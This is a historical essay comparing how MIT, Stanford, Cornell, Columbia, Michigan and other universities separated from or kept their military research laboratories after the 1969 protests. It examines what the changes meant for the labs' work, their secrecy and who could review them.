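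The Instrumentation Laboratory's next big project, designing the guidance for Trident, the Navy's planned successor to Poseidon, brought these criteria into sharp conflict. The problem mattered to the country and few other groups had comparable experience, but Trident was plainly a weapon intended for deployment. MIT held up the proposal while people debated whether it met the new standard. The laboratory had designed the guidance for both of the Navy's earlier submarine missiles, and Morgan and colleagues describe Trident as key to the laboratory's future.

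Laboratory staff resented the reviews, and some reportedly called the Sheehan panel the "morals committee". Student activists complained that the panel worked in secret and included too few students. Meanwhile, Johnson had replaced Draper as director with Charles Miller, a civil engineer who specialised in using computers to study cities. MIT called this a retirement, but Draper told reporters he had been fired. He said he had no objection to a laboratory for urban problems, but asked, "why tear down what we've already built up?" The Harvard Crimson reported that he also expected the shortage of civilian money to drive some researchers away. In November, protesters tried to block the laboratory's entrances until the police cleared the streets.

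Conversion was also losing some support among the people who knew most about it. In March 1970 Ascher Shapiro, a professor at the Fluid Mechanics Laboratory, spoke in favour of separation. He argued that the federal budget determined how much military research was done, and that if MIT tried to convert its large laboratories, they would compete with everyone else for scarce civilian funds.

On 20 May 1970 Johnson announced that MIT would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then renamed after Draper. He said MIT had no right to weaken it by imposing a restriction "that neither the laboratory nor its contractors are willing to accept". Outside observers suspected that the administration had failed to find enough money for civilian projects. Both explanations are plausible and closely related, since civilian funding on the scale of Trident might have made the restriction much easier to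 accept.

The year was a weak test of conversion. The Fluid Mechanics Laboratory took about three years to change its mix of work, and it started with a tiny budget and staff who wanted the change. The Instrumentation Laboratory had less than one academic year, a committee that could hold up military proposals and no comparable source of civilian ones. Many of its staff also liked their existing work, and 236 of them signed a petition supporting the Poseidon programme. The episode does show that restricting one kind of work does not bring in sponsors for another.

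### Three years to independence

MIT first made the laboratory a separate division with its own board, under Albert Hill, the university's vice president for research. Hill's task force considered three main options. Employees could buy the laboratory with their retirement fund, a large defence contractor could take it over as an operating division, or it could become an independent nonprofit corporation. The board chose the nonprofit.

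Morgan and colleagues value the nonprofit form because it let the laboratory act as a neutral adviser. It could design a guidance system that no company owned, and several firms could then compete to build it. A division of one contractor would have struggled to persuade the government or the contractor's rivals that its advice was impartial. Employee ownership would have avoided that conflict, but staff pensions would have depended on the next missile contract.

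The process took until 1973. Some MIT officials tried to reverse the decision because they feared the cost and the bad publicity. The university's comptroller had warned in 1969 that MIT might have to find another $12 million for overheads without the laboratories. In MIT's *Report of the President* (1972), Johnson wrote that a general downturn in the field the laboratory knew best had probably slowed "disengagement". The laboratory's market was therefore shrinking before it left.

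The Pentagon helped make the new corporation viable. Foster, the official who had asked Lincoln for help in Vietnam, supported transferring the laboratory's government contracts to it and later joined its board. Robert Duffy, a retired Air Force general who had managed missile guidance programmes, became its first president. John Kirk, the vice president, had been a technical adviser to the American commanders in Vietnam. The Charles Stark Draper Laboratory became independent on 1 July 1973.

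The Navy gave the laboratory responsibility for the Trident I guidance system in 1971, while it was still legally a division of MIT. The university had apparently stopped holding the laboratory to the 1969 rule after deciding to separate from it.

### Why Lincoln Laboratory stayed

Johnson concluded that Lincoln's programmes already complied with the rule. The rule allowed secret and military research and forbade only the development of weapons meant for deployment, and Lincoln rarely took its work that far. In the 1950s, for example, it designed SAGE, a network of radars and computers for air defence, but left turning it into a working system to MITRE, a nonprofit spin-off, because MIT did not consider such engineering academic enough.

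Bridger gives two more reasons why MIT kept Lincoln. Lincoln had a reputation as a critic of missile defence, whereas campus protesters associated the Instrumentation Laboratory with Poseidon's multiple warheads. Lincoln was also out of sight in the suburbs, and MIT could move any remaining classified projects there. The rule therefore distinguished between two types of engineering more than between military and civilian research. Lincoln passed even though almost all its money came from the Pentagon and the Pounds panel had criticised it for keeping the people-detecting radar after the testing stage.

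Keeping Lincoln made it more civilian only briefly. In the 1970s its staff took up some research on health and energy, but the laboratory then moved further towards military applications. By the early 1980s about a quarter of its budget came from President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. In 1986 a second MIT panel found that Lincoln had not followed the Pounds panel's advice to do more non-defence research and teaching. John Deutch, then MIT's provost, said the plan had "just not worked out" and blamed priorities in Washington. MIT took no steps to separate from the laboratory.

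By 2002 Lincoln was the only part of MIT that did classified research. Its contract required government approval before it released any information to the public, even unclassified information. MIT's faculty committee worried that professors who worked with Lincoln could have their own papers subject to Pentagon review, and it suggested a separate fund for joint campus research without that requirement. It also wanted MIT to keep managing Lincoln actively, to protect the independence and quality of its research. That job fell to a small group, since only fifteen people on the main campus, all senior officials or board members, were required to hold clearances. The professors and students who had questioned the laboratory in 1969 would have had no general right to see its classified work.

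### What Draper did after it left

After independence, Draper's main product was still missile guidance. Trident I first flew in 1977 and entered service in 1979. The Air Force chose a Draper design for its MX missile, which could carry up to ten warheads and first flew in 1983. That year Draper also began full-scale work on guidance for Trident II. According to Wiltshire's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*, a newspaper article from around 1980, Draper's 1979 annual report named "strategic systems for the Air Force and for the Navy" as its main field.

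NASA remained a sponsor, though on a smaller scale than at the peak of Apollo. In 1972 Draper's engineers adapted the Apollo computer to fly a former Navy jet, with no mechanical link between the pilot's controls and the wings and tail. Modern aircraft use descendants of this system. Draper also designed the software that controlled the Space Shuttle in orbit and worked on guidance for the Skylab space station and submarines that could rescue the crews of other submarines.

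A yearly breakdown of the budget by sponsor would best show how far the balance shifted, but staff numbers give a rougher guide. In 1969, about half of the laboratory's more than 2,000 employees worked for NASA. After some cuts around the time of the separation, the laboratory grew again, and in 1988 it had just over 2,000 full-time employees. Since missile guidance was by then its main business, defence contracts had probably replaced most of the lost Apollo work.

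Independence did give Draper's staff some room to try ideas that no sponsor had ordered. After the separation, the laboratory could charge a fee on its contracts, and it used part of the proceeds for research that its own engineers proposed, though the projects still had to be relevant to sponsors' needs. This money paid for a spinning mirror for an Army laser and for prototype planetary rovers, which Draper built with MIT.

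The fund mattered more when the missile work ran out. Trident II development was winding down in the late 1980s, the defence budget was about to fall, and a new law made it harder for agencies to give Draper contracts without competition. The number of full-time employees fell by roughly 45%, from just over 2,000 in 1988 to 1,104 in 1995. Over 60% of the reduction came from early retirement and other voluntary departures, and the rest from layoffs. Draper's board put more money into the laboratory's own research, hoping to find new uses for its skills, and in 1993 the laboratory formed an alliance to bring its miniature motion sensors to the car industry. But recovery also depended on its old sponsor, the Navy office behind the submarine missiles, which spent 18 months winning approval for a 1994 agreement that let defence agencies hire Draper more quickly, for up to $210 million over three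 years.

### Openness on campus and at Draper

The clearest gain in openness was at MIT. Johnson recalled being surprised, early in his time there, to learn that some student theses were classified. Until the late 1960s the Instrumentation Laboratory had an officer who worked to declassify theses. MIT's written rules in 1945 allowed restrictions on publication only for "exceptional and important reasons". In 1961 MIT accepted that it would need secret contracts for some time, as long as the work was of great national importance and did not unduly interfere with teaching and open research. The 1966 rules were strict again but exempted the two special laboratories.

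In 1975, two years after Draper left, MIT required the provost's approval for any classified project or thesis on campus, exempting only Lincoln. By 2002 no provost had approved one. That year, as the government tightened security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a committee reviewed the policy and recommended a complete ban on classified research on campus. It argued that secrecy would divide staff into two classes and that a student's thesis could be classified halfway through. It also advised MIT to keep refusing contracts that let officials check results for "sensitive" information, a term nobody had defined.

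MIT could be this strict partly because it had somewhere else to keep classified documents. The committee did not want them on campus, but it recommended that professors who needed them read them at Lincoln or Draper, as some already did at Draper. MIT graduate students could also do their thesis research at Draper as Draper Fellows, and 725 of them completed degrees between 1973 and 1998.

Draper may also have become more open. In 1969 every employee needed a clearance, but in 2002 most of its buildings and research were unclassified, with small secure areas for the rest. Little of this change can be credited to the separation, because nearly thirty years had passed since it happened, the Cold War had ended and Draper had lost almost half its staff.

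Students could still find it hard to learn what they were joining. Wiltshire reported that more than 300 MIT students worked, studied or did research at Draper in one year around 1980. The MIT catalogue described the work as guidance for "aerospace and marine vehicles", while Draper's annual report named Trident I and cruise missiles. One graduate student told her that people who went to work there should know more about its moral implications.

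### Who could still question the work

During the trial year, people who did not work for the laboratory could question its managers in public and help delay a missile proposal. After separation, that power belonged to Draper's board and sponsors. About a third of the directors had an MIT affiliation in 1979, so the university was still well informed. But a director's job is to look after the corporation, and these directors no longer had to answer to an MIT committee for the choice of projects.

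Protesters picketed Draper every week but had no formal power over it. In 1983 a campaign collected enough signatures for a local vote on making Cambridge, home to both MIT and Draper, a nuclear-free zone. The measure would have threatened Draper's missile work there. The city council tried to keep the question off the ballot, but the state's highest court overruled it. Draper ran a professional campaign against the measure, funded by donors across the country, and MIT's president, Paul Gray, also opposed it. Voters rejected the measure by 60% to 40%.

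The referendum came closer to oversight than the pickets did, because the voters could have stopped the work and most had no financial stake in it. But they knew much less about it than the Pounds panel had, and they could only accept or reject a general ban, whereas a committee could approve work on the Space Shuttle and turn down Trident. Morgan and colleagues read the result as a refusal to let officials limit "academic research". That term poorly describes guidance work for nuclear missiles at a corporation that had left its university ten years earlier.

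### What separation itself caused

Leslie concludes that at Draper "nothing had changed except on paper", and the evidence on the missile work largely supports him. Draper provided the guidance for each of the Navy's new submarine missiles, as the laboratory had under MIT. The MX system used a floating-ball design that the laboratory had begun in 1957 and gyroscopes that Draper first developed with NASA's money. The decline in civilian work after 1969 also had an obvious cause other than separation, because Apollo was ending.

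MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory and asked it to diversify, but the resulting change was modest and did not last. Lincoln and Draper both did more work on missile programmes in the early 1980s, when the government was spending heavily on them. Neither MIT's ownership of Lincoln nor Draper's independence did much to counter the sponsor's priorities.

But the decision to separate did allow the laboratory to take the Trident contract, which it had no clear way to do under the 1969 rule. If the managers who testified about Poseidon were right, enforcing the rule and keeping the laboratory would probably have led the Navy to turn to industry, pay more and perhaps wait longer. The missiles would still have existed. Draper's engineers might have moved to the companies that built them, or some might have found civilian work at a much smaller MIT laboratory. Nobody can say which, because the trial ended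 too soon.

The model by Aghion and colleagues assumes that a university lets its scientists choose their own research. MIT, however, was restricting work that many of the laboratory's engineers wanted to do. Separation lifted those restrictions, and the engineers built missile guidance systems, which they and their sponsor wanted but the protesters opposed.

Some of the changes at MIT might have happened without any separation. Its Center for International Studies decided in the 1960s to phase out classified research and closed its last room of secret files in 1972, while remaining part of the university. But giving up Draper made a general ban much easier, because MIT would otherwise have had to exempt a large laboratory doing secret work beside the campus. It also left the professors and students who had held up the Trident proposal with no say over Draper's projects.

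## Stanford, Cornell, Johns Hopkins and others compared

Several other universities faced MIT's choice at about the same time. Stanford sold a research institute, Cornell went to court for the right to sell a laboratory, Columbia closed one and Michigan turned one into a nonprofit corporation. Johns Hopkins, Pennsylvania State University (Penn State) and the University of California kept theirs. Stanford's case has the fullest records. Within three weeks in the spring of 1969, the university all but banned secret research on campus and decided to give up the institute, which did such research a couple of miles away.

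### How the Stanford Research Institute came to depend on the military

Stanford set up the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1946 as a nonprofit to do research for companies in the western United States. Its founders expected industry to donate money, according to *A History of Stanford Research Institute* from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. Few companies did, so SRI began to take government contracts. Stanford's president, Donald Tresidder, objected because he thought relying too heavily on government work might limit academic freedom.

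SRI turned to military work because it needed money. Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, describes how SRI lost money in its early years and stayed afloat on about $600,000 in advances from Stanford. A new director then sought military contracts. Within a few years revenue rose from $2 million to $10 million, and a yearly loss of $60,000 became a surplus of $325,000. By 1965 the government supplied 82% of SRI's revenue and the military supplied 78% of the government's share, so about 64% of the total came from the military.

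By 1968 SRI was nearly as big as Stanford's own research effort. It had 1,500 professional staff to Stanford's 1,000 faculty, and $64 million in contract revenue to Stanford's $76 million. Its contracts included studies of land reform in Vietnam, chemical weapons, and surveillance for counterinsurgency (operations against guerrilla movements) in Thailand. Woodward's *SRI International, Inc* reports that by 1969 secret work on chemical and biological warfare and counterinsurgency made up only 10% of SRI's research.

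Stanford had the legal power to change SRI's direction at any time, because its trustees elected SRI's directors every year and could dissolve the institute, as Bauer and Cleaver, two students who studied the relationship in 1969, pointed out. The trustees let the military share grow instead. Several of the directors they elected came from aerospace and electronics companies, so the board had little reason to object to defence work.

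University ownership did little to protect dissenting staff either. When SRI's president told a meeting that nobody had to work on a project they found morally objectionable, a young physicist replied that SRI had pressured him into chemical warfare research, and SRI fired him. The story comes from Look magazine, through an editor's note to Bauer and Cleaver's report, and the claim of pressure is the physicist's own account. But SRI's executive vice president publicly defended the firing, saying that such people had to decide whether they supported the organisation.

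### The committee's proposal and the trustees' decision

In October 1968, after students demanded an end to Stanford's involvement in Southeast Asia, the acting president appointed a committee to study the university's relationship with SRI. It had five professors, five students and two members of the president's choosing, according to Hartwig (2010), in *Guide to the Stanford-SRI Study Committee Records*. It reported in April 1969, and its members disagreed about what to do:

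- The majority wanted Stanford to sell SRI to itself, on condition that SRI would not do chemical weapons, counterinsurgency or other "morally offensive" research.
- Some members thought such conditions too vague to enforce. They wanted Stanford to get the best price it could and spend the money on something useful.
- A minority wanted conversion, with Stanford taking firmer control of SRI.

An index in the A3M Historical Archive, a collection of documents from the protest movement, lists seven of the twelve members as signatories of the majority's statement. Two of the seven also signed separate statements, so support for the compromise was not very firm.

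Committee members Bauer and Cleaver wrote part of the case for conversion. They argued that a sale would not stop the research. Their plan would have ended work for the war in Southeast Asia and on chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but allowed other military research. The university community would have controlled SRI, and the people affected by its research would have had some say in it.

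In their report, Bauer and Cleaver also argued that SRI's civilian work served its sponsors, which is a problem for supporters of conversion. An SRI air pollution expert had testified in favour of a power company whose president sat on SRI's board. His research, paid for by the American Petroleum Institute, emphasised natural sources of pollution such as swamps. Bauer and Cleaver opposed SRI and chose examples that supported their case. Still, if they were right, replacing the Pentagon with civilian clients would have ended SRI's weapons work without making its researchers independent.

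SRI's staff mostly opposed both plans. Leslie reports that they thought SRI could not afford to buy itself on the majority's terms and found the idea of an oversight committee insulting. A poll found little support among them for limits on contracts and considerable support for leaving Stanford. Some staff disagreed, including one who wrote to SRI's president that the students deserved a hearing and that Stanford should keep SRI under new research guidelines, according to the A3M Historical Archive.

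In early May 1969 Stanford's faculty senate asked for more study and a decision by the autumn. On 13 May the trustees instead announced that they would give up SRI without restrictions, adding only a hope that it would commit itself to a stronger social agenda. They said that restrictions or forced reform would cripple a first-rate laboratory, and that a merger would ignore the wishes of SRI's staff and draw Stanford into applied contract research on a scale that did not suit a university.

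Under the terms set in January 1970, SRI would pay Stanford 1% of its gross operating revenue until the payments reached $25 million. At its 1969 revenue of $58 million, SRI would have paid $580,000 a year for 43 years. Stanford gave up control of SRI's contracts but would receive more each year if SRI won more of them, including military ones. If the trustees had attached the committee's conditions, they would have reduced SRI's revenue and possibly what Stanford received.

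Many of the protesters had wanted Stanford to keep SRI, and the student newspaper had said it should. To put off buyers, the movement planned a newspaper advertisement calling SRI a bad risk. After the announcement, with SRI's ownership already settled, students blocked the entrance to one of its buildings, and the police drove them back with clubs and tear gas.

### The ban on secret research at Stanford

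The dispute over secret work on campus had started three years earlier, in 1966, when Stanford admitted that its electronics laboratories had run a CIA study of communications and surveillance for eight years. The laboratories also had secret contracts with the armed forces.

Frederick Terman, the engineer who had done most to build up Stanford's defence research, argued that academic freedom included a professor's freedom to do secret work. He pointed out that Harvard banned such research but let its professors do it as consultants or through joint programmes with MIT. William Rambo, who also defended the contracts, said secrecy mattered little in practice because nearly all the faculty involved and a third of the students had clearances. A faculty committee spent a year on the question and in 1967 left the rules largely unchanged. It said keeping students out of secret projects would be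 objectionable paternalism.

These arguments consider only how secrecy affects the people inside a project. They don't answer the objection that a colleague without a clearance cannot check the result. Students also occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory for nine days in April 1969, before the faculty returned to the matter. On 24 April the faculty senate passed guidelines that effectively removed classified research from campus. Rambo described the mood as close to hysteria. He was an interested party, but the senate had reversed a considered judgement from only two years before under pressure.

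The electronics laboratories had about $2 million in secret contracts that broke the new rules. By autumn one of the affected laboratories had closed. Twenty-five of its staff moved to SRI, taking $800,000 in contracts and $300,000 in overhead payments, which cover shared costs such as buildings and administration. Six others started their own businesses. If all the contracts that moved were banned ones, about 40% of the banned work continued at SRI, done by at least some of the same people.

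Because of the ban, students and professors no longer worked on campus projects they could not discuss with colleagues. But the rest of the world learned no more about the transferred research than before, and Stanford's faculty lost the power to restrict it.

### SRI after 1970

The Stanford Research Institute became independent of the university in 1970 and was renamed SRI International in 1977. Cook (1980), in *Planning for research freedom at SRI*, describes an institute with a board that chose its own successors, no endowment, and income from client contracts. Stanford's trustees therefore no longer had any say in who ran SRI, and SRI had no money of its own to fall back on if a client objected to its choices.

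SRI's revenue grew from about $65 million in 1968 to $163 million in 1981, but consumer prices in the United States rose by a factor of about 2.6 over the same period, so its real income hardly changed. Independence did not ruin SRI, but it did not bring rapid growth either.

SRI's main military programmes continued long after July 1969, when the trade magazine Aviation Week reported that it was taking a "fresh direction" as an independent institute. INFORMS lists three research centres, for Army tactics, naval warfare and strategic studies, that began in the 1950s and ran into the 1980s. The naval centre evaluated more than 250 systems. SRI also continued secret work, including radar studies. Its Artificial Intelligence Center, which dated from the early 1960s, got more money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, than from any other funder.

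SRI also did plenty of civilian work, such as a malaria drug and financial services planning for banks. But it had done civilian work under Stanford too, on projects ranging from cheque processing to Disneyland. Without a yearly breakdown of revenue by client, it is hard to tell whether the military share rose or fell after the separation.

In the early 1980s, Woodward writes, the government began to watch its military contracts more closely, and SRI lost some to competitors. SRI moved into management consulting to depend less on the government, but it could not match the established firms. In 1991 the consulting group lost an estimated $7 million, and SRI as a whole lost $15.8 million.

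The opposite happened at the Sarnoff laboratory in New Jersey, which General Electric had given to SRI. Sarnoff did mostly corporate research, and about 13% of its contracts were with the government. SRI's president wanted to raise that to 50%, since Sarnoff's electronics had many military uses. That plan also ran into trouble, because military contracts were becoming harder to win. In both cases SRI's managers were looking for paying clients, much as the director who first sought military contracts had done under Stanford.

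### The defence contracts that stayed on campus

The 1969 ban covered secret research, so unclassified military research could stay at Stanford. To learn what that research was for, a group of students ran a course under faculty sponsorship, surveyed professors, interviewed military officials and searched the Defense Department's files for descriptions of the same projects. On 9 February 1971 Stanford's faculty held 96 research contracts with the department, worth $12.6 million, and 15 development contracts, worth $1.5 million. Leslie puts the university's military contracts for 1969 at $16.4 million. The two figures may not be exactly comparable, but Stanford evidently kept most of its defence money after the ban.

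The group found that professors often described their work in terms of broad scientific questions, while the department's files listed a military use for the same work. One physicist studied semiconductors whose atoms have no regular arrangement, and the Army's description linked this research to the light-sensitive materials in night-vision devices. The physicist replied that there was "absolutely no connection." When the students asked an Army research official about the difference, he said that basic research, like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder.

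Two members of the group published a summary in the journal Science in November 1974, and it explained how both descriptions could be honest. The armed services worked backwards from a task to a research topic. In the Army's case, the steps went roughly like this:

1. Officers identified a task that troops performed badly, such as a foot soldier's communication with his commander.
2. An Army laboratory turned this into a need for equipment, such as a better radio.
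3. Engineers worked out what the equipment required, such as circuits that used very little power.
4. The Army's research office compared this with existing technology and drew up a list of research goals.

Stanford had a contract to study low-power circuits. A professor who knew only about the last step could sincerely think of the project as pure electronics.

Proposals also went through two reviews. Outside scientists judged whether the work was good, and scientists in the military's laboratories judged whether it would help them. The department paid only for proposals that passed both, and it received between four and ten times as many as it could fund. It could therefore shape the whole programme, without telling any professor what to do, by picking the good proposals that suited its plans.

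Sponsors sometimes wanted a by-product of the research. The Navy helped pay for a Stanford particle accelerator, although most of the physics had no obvious military use. A Navy official told Congress that the accelerator needed a very powerful refrigerator, and that this technology could lead to more compact and efficient radar.

The development contracts were closer to weapons. A radar measures distance by timing how long a pulse takes to bounce back. An aircraft can fool it by recording the pulse and sending it back after a delay, which makes the aircraft seem further away. Stanford researchers had military contracts to study devices that can delay a signal in this way, and a trade magazine credited Stanford with a component that reduced signal loss in them. A rule that had removed secret research from campus still allowed this work.

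The Defense Department accepted that the descriptions differed but saw nothing improper in this. Its officials said they did not require professors to explain the military value of a proposal, and that the agencies used their own descriptions to screen projects for relevance. Congress had also just told the department, through the Mansfield Amendment, to fund only research with a direct military purpose.

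Officials may therefore have invented military uses afterwards to satisfy Congress. An Army official denied this, saying the descriptions put existing standards into writing. Most of the contracts also dated from before the amendment. But officials had a strong reason to tell both Congress and the students that they had not wasted the money. Noam Chomsky, who had pushed MIT to restrict its own weapons work, said in 2016 that the military did not care what university scientists did and was mainly a channel for subsidising high technology.

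The two-part review is better evidence for the students' view than the descriptions, because it shows that relevance affected who got money. It doesn't show how much a different sponsor would have changed the research. The semiconductor physicist later conceded that his results might conceivably help with night vision, but thought this no more likely than if a civilian agency had paid for them. Testing his claim would have required comparing Stanford's military projects with similar ones on civilian grants, and the group studied only the military projects.

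Killian's praise for the Navy's "benign sponsorship" is compatible with all this. Professors had a good deal of freedom because they could publish and choose their methods. The sponsor exerted its influence by choosing which professors to fund.

### Cornell's contested sale

The Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory was near Buffalo, in a different part of New York State from the university. The aircraft manufacturer Curtiss-Wright gave it to Cornell in 1945, partly for a tax deduction, and other aircraft companies contributed $675,000 to run it. It did military research, including secret counterinsurgency work in Thailand, and also studied pollution, car safety and fingerprint identification.

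Marsh's ruling in *Lefkowitz v. Cornell University* gives the clearest account of the break. After protests, a Cornell committee found that few students used the laboratory and that its work abroad might conflict with the university's growing programme of international studies. It recommended separation. In September 1968 Cornell's trustees accepted a $25 million offer from EDP Technology, a company in Washington. Employees of the laboratory had offered $15 million.

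New York's attorney general sued to stop the sale. He argued that Curtiss-Wright had given the laboratory for the public benefit and that Cornell could not sell it to a profit-making company, as Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon* reported while the case was under way. His complaint did not concern weapons. The trial judge agreed with him, but Marsh's appeal court did not, because nothing in the deed clearly obliged Cornell to run the laboratory for ever. It let Cornell sell as long as the university used the proceeds for "the advancement of science and education". All seven judges of the state's highest court, the New York Court of Appeals, concurred in the final ruling, *Lefkowitz v. Cornell University* (1971).

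The attorney general came close to meeting the conditions for real oversight. He knew about the deal, could block it for years and had no financial interest in it. But the law let him ask only whether the sale respected the terms of the gift, not what the laboratory should study, so a sale to a nonprofit that did only weapons research might have satisfied him.

Cornell won the case, but EDP could not raise the money. In 1972 the university turned the laboratory into a company called Calspan and sold the shares to the public. Calspan has since had several owners and has continued to do flight research and vehicle safety work. University at Buffalo's *Veridian Gives Gift of Knowledge to UB Libraries* (2002) announced that the public could see the laboratory's collection of research reports, some from the 1940s, for the first time. Cornell had not opened the reports in the 26 years it owned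 the laboratory.

### Columbia and the sponsor that left

Columbia University's Hudson Laboratories, which studied underwater sound for the Navy, closed because the Navy withdrew its funding. Lists of universities that broke with the military after the protests often include Columbia, but Physics Today's *State and Society* (1968) reported that the Navy had decided to end its support and spend the money in its own laboratories. Columbia could not replace $4.8 million a year, so it announced that it would close the laboratory by June 1969. About 300 people had to look for other jobs, although some projects could continue elsewhere in the university.

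Campus protests may have made Columbia less willing to fight for the laboratory, or the Navy less willing to stay. In either case, the laboratory could not survive without the Navy's money. The underwater research did not end with the laboratory, since the Navy planned to fund such projects at places it ran.

### Michigan's half-separation

The University of Michigan ran the Willow Run Laboratories at an airport about fifteen miles from its campus. *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs* (Rohde, 2026) describes the laboratories' work on missiles, radar and infrared sensors, and how staff travelled to Vietnam and Thailand to help the armed forces. Rohde teaches at Michigan and wrote the paper to argue against a new partnership with Los Alamos, so she chose her evidence with a purpose, but much of it is still damaging to the laboratories. In the 1950s, a committee of only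 scientists and engineers could not agree on any basic reason for the university to do this work, but recommended keeping the laboratories because they brought in too much money to give up.

The committee then tried to bring the laboratories closer to campus. It set aside about 5% of one large surveillance contract for grants to Michigan professors. Psychologists and philosophers, among others, described their existing interests as contributions to combat surveillance, which military sponsors called "painting projects blue". Rohde thinks that the professors changed their research questions as well as their wording, which matters because a change of wording alone would do little harm. The Stanford evidence gives her some support, because a sponsor that chooses among many proposals rewards people whose work really fits its plans.

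Closer ties did not make the results easier to share. Willow Run's sensors could have helped detect oil spills, deforestation and crop disease, but its sponsors stopped its staff from sharing the technology with Michigan's environmental scientists.

In 1968 Michigan banned research whose specific purpose was to kill or incapacitate people. It also banned contracts that let a sponsor approve publication, unless the work would contribute significantly to knowledge. Rohde treats these rules as the reason Willow Run had to leave the university. But Michigan Daily's *Research proposal* (1971) said that in practice the rules stopped only work on actual weapons, not on the radar and sensors that made weapons more effective.

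In February 1972 the university's governing board, the Regents, considered a much stricter rule that would have ended all research whose results had to stay unpublished for more than a year. The Regents rejected it and instead voted 7–1 to separate from Willow Run, according to Michigan Daily (1972). Separation was therefore partly a way to avoid a ban. The state guaranteed a $2 million loan so the laboratories could pay their bills while waiting for the government to reimburse them.

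After the separation, two engineering laboratories on campus still had four classified projects worth about $336,000. The share of secret research that left is less certain. The same report says Willow Run did about 90% of the university's classified research, but *Why hasn't Willow Run run* (Barkin, 1972), published in the same newspaper a few weeks earlier, put the figure at 60%. If the lower figure is right, the university would have kept a substantial amount of secret work.

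The new institute was named the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan. *Willow Run War Labs Seek County Aid*, an article in a local activist newspaper, complained that it was still developing surveillance weapons. One month after the institute separated from the university, professors were still spending a lot of their working time at the laboratories, according to *Willow Run*, an article in the student paper. The institute became well known for using sensors to study floods, crops and glaciers, as well as for military surveillance. Most of its research moved into a profit-making company in 1997. Veridian, which by then owned Calspan, bought that company two years later, putting the former Cornell and Michigan laboratories under one corporate owner.

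### The laboratories that universities kept

Johns Hopkins kept its Applied Physics Laboratory, which worked mainly for the Navy and developed guided missiles. Penn State kept its Ordnance Research Laboratory, which studied sound and the movement of objects through water, also for the Navy. Penn State renamed it the Applied Research Laboratory in 1973 and continued the Navy work.

Both laboratories still belong to their universities, although the *Annotated List of 36 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* records that they left the government's register of such centres in the 1978 fiscal year. They lost a contract status when they left, and both now have the separate status of university affiliated research centre.

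The same list shows that the protests do not explain every change of this period, because the government was cutting back this kind of arrangement in general. Columbia's Hudson Laboratories came off it at the end of the 1969 fiscal year, and centres at American University and the University of Wisconsin that worked for the Army followed in 1970. But in 1972 the government also removed more than two dozen education research centres, which had nothing to do with weapons.

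Los Alamos was an unusual university laboratory. The University of California managed it alone until 2006 and has shared its management since, but the laboratory is in New Mexico, hundreds of miles from any of the university's campuses. Its sponsor was the Army during the war, then the Atomic Energy Commission and later the Department of Energy. Its scientists helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, and also produced medical isotopes and studied black holes. The work became more varied after the Cold War, when leaders expected disarmament, but weapons work has become more prominent again since the government began modernising its nuclear arsenal in 2010. The emphasis on weapons changed with national policy, even though the university was a manager throughout.

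The commission had good reasons to like this arrangement. Henry Smyth, a physicist who helped design it, said such laboratories gave the government "secrecy, and big groups of scientists who will take orders". That is compatible with the independence scientists hoped to find in a university laboratory, because a scientist might be free to decide how to solve a problem but have very little say in choosing it.

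Michigan has now agreed to something similar. In 2024 it announced a $1.25 billion computing centre with Los Alamos, which will get 85% of the floor space and has confirmed that it will use its part mainly for research on nuclear weapons. The university will get the other 15% and is responsible for $850 million of the cost. It says that its part will help with medicine, energy and weather forecasting, and that its professors' research will be distinct from the weapons studies. University officials have admitted that they will probably not know what happens in the Los Alamos part. At Willow Run, by contrast, a committee of university officials with clearances reviewed the contracts and could see what it was approving, though it was not strict.

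### The cases side by side

| Laboratory and university | Date and outcome | Main sponsor | Later work | Openness | Who could review it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draper, MIT | 1973, independent nonprofit | Navy, Air Force, NASA | Mostly missile guidance until the late 1980s | Most buildings and research unclassified by 2002 | Its own board and sponsors |
| Lincoln, MIT | Kept | Defense Department | Brief diversification, then missile defence | MIT's only site for classified research by 2002 | Senior MIT officials with clearances, and the sponsor |
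| SRI, Stanford | 1970, independent nonprofit | Defense Department | Military research alongside civilian and commercial work | Classified work continued | A board that chose its own successors, and clients |
| Aeronautical Laboratory, Cornell | 1972, sold to shareholders | Defense Department and industry | Flight research and vehicle safety | Older reports became public in 2002 | Shareholders and clients |
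| Hudson, Columbia | 1969, closed | Navy | Some projects continued in the university | No later laboratory | Nobody, as the laboratory had closed |
| Willow Run, Michigan | 1972, independent nonprofit | Army, Navy, Air Force | Military surveillance and environmental sensing | Largely classified before the break | Its own board and sponsors |
| Applied Physics Laboratory, Johns Hopkins | Kept | Navy | Missiles and other defence work | Includes classified work | The university as manager, and the Navy |
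| Ordnance Research Laboratory, Penn State | Kept, renamed in 1973 | Navy | Underwater research | Includes classified work | The university as manager, and the Navy |
| Los Alamos, University of California | Kept; management shared since 2006 | Army in wartime, then Atomic Energy Commission, then Department of Energy | Nuclear weapons and related science | Weapons work classified, some science open | The university as manager, and the sponsor |

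Every laboratory that survived separation continued to work for the armed forces, and so did the three besides Lincoln that universities kept. Only Hudson stopped, after its sponsor had withdrawn. This pattern fits the view that the sponsor influenced the direction of research more than the owner did, but it would also appear if ownership had a moderate effect. If separation had raised the military share of a laboratory's income from 50% to 65%, for example, the table would look the same, because nobody published the share year by year for any of these laboratories before and after the change.

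The universities that separated from their laboratories had usually faced organised protest, and those laboratories did work that protesters could easily connect with Vietnam or nuclear war. They might therefore have remained more military than other laboratories even if their universities had kept them. Distance from campus probably mattered less than it appears to. Lincoln's suburban site may have helped MIT to keep it, but Michigan and Cornell both gave up their laboratories, although Willow Run was fifteen miles from the Michigan campus and Cornell's laboratory was in another city.

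The defence budget also changed, falling as the Vietnam War wound down and rising steeply in the early 1980s. A laboratory that did more civilian work in the 1970s may have been short of military contracts, and one that returned to weapons a few years later may have done so because more military funding was available. Only the MIT pair allows a reasonably fair comparison over the same years.

Protest produces committees, court cases and newspaper reports, so the laboratories that universities gave up are much better documented than the ones they kept. Johns Hopkins and Penn State may have had serious internal arguments about secrecy that left little trace, so the lack of recorded conflict does not show that the arrangement worked well.

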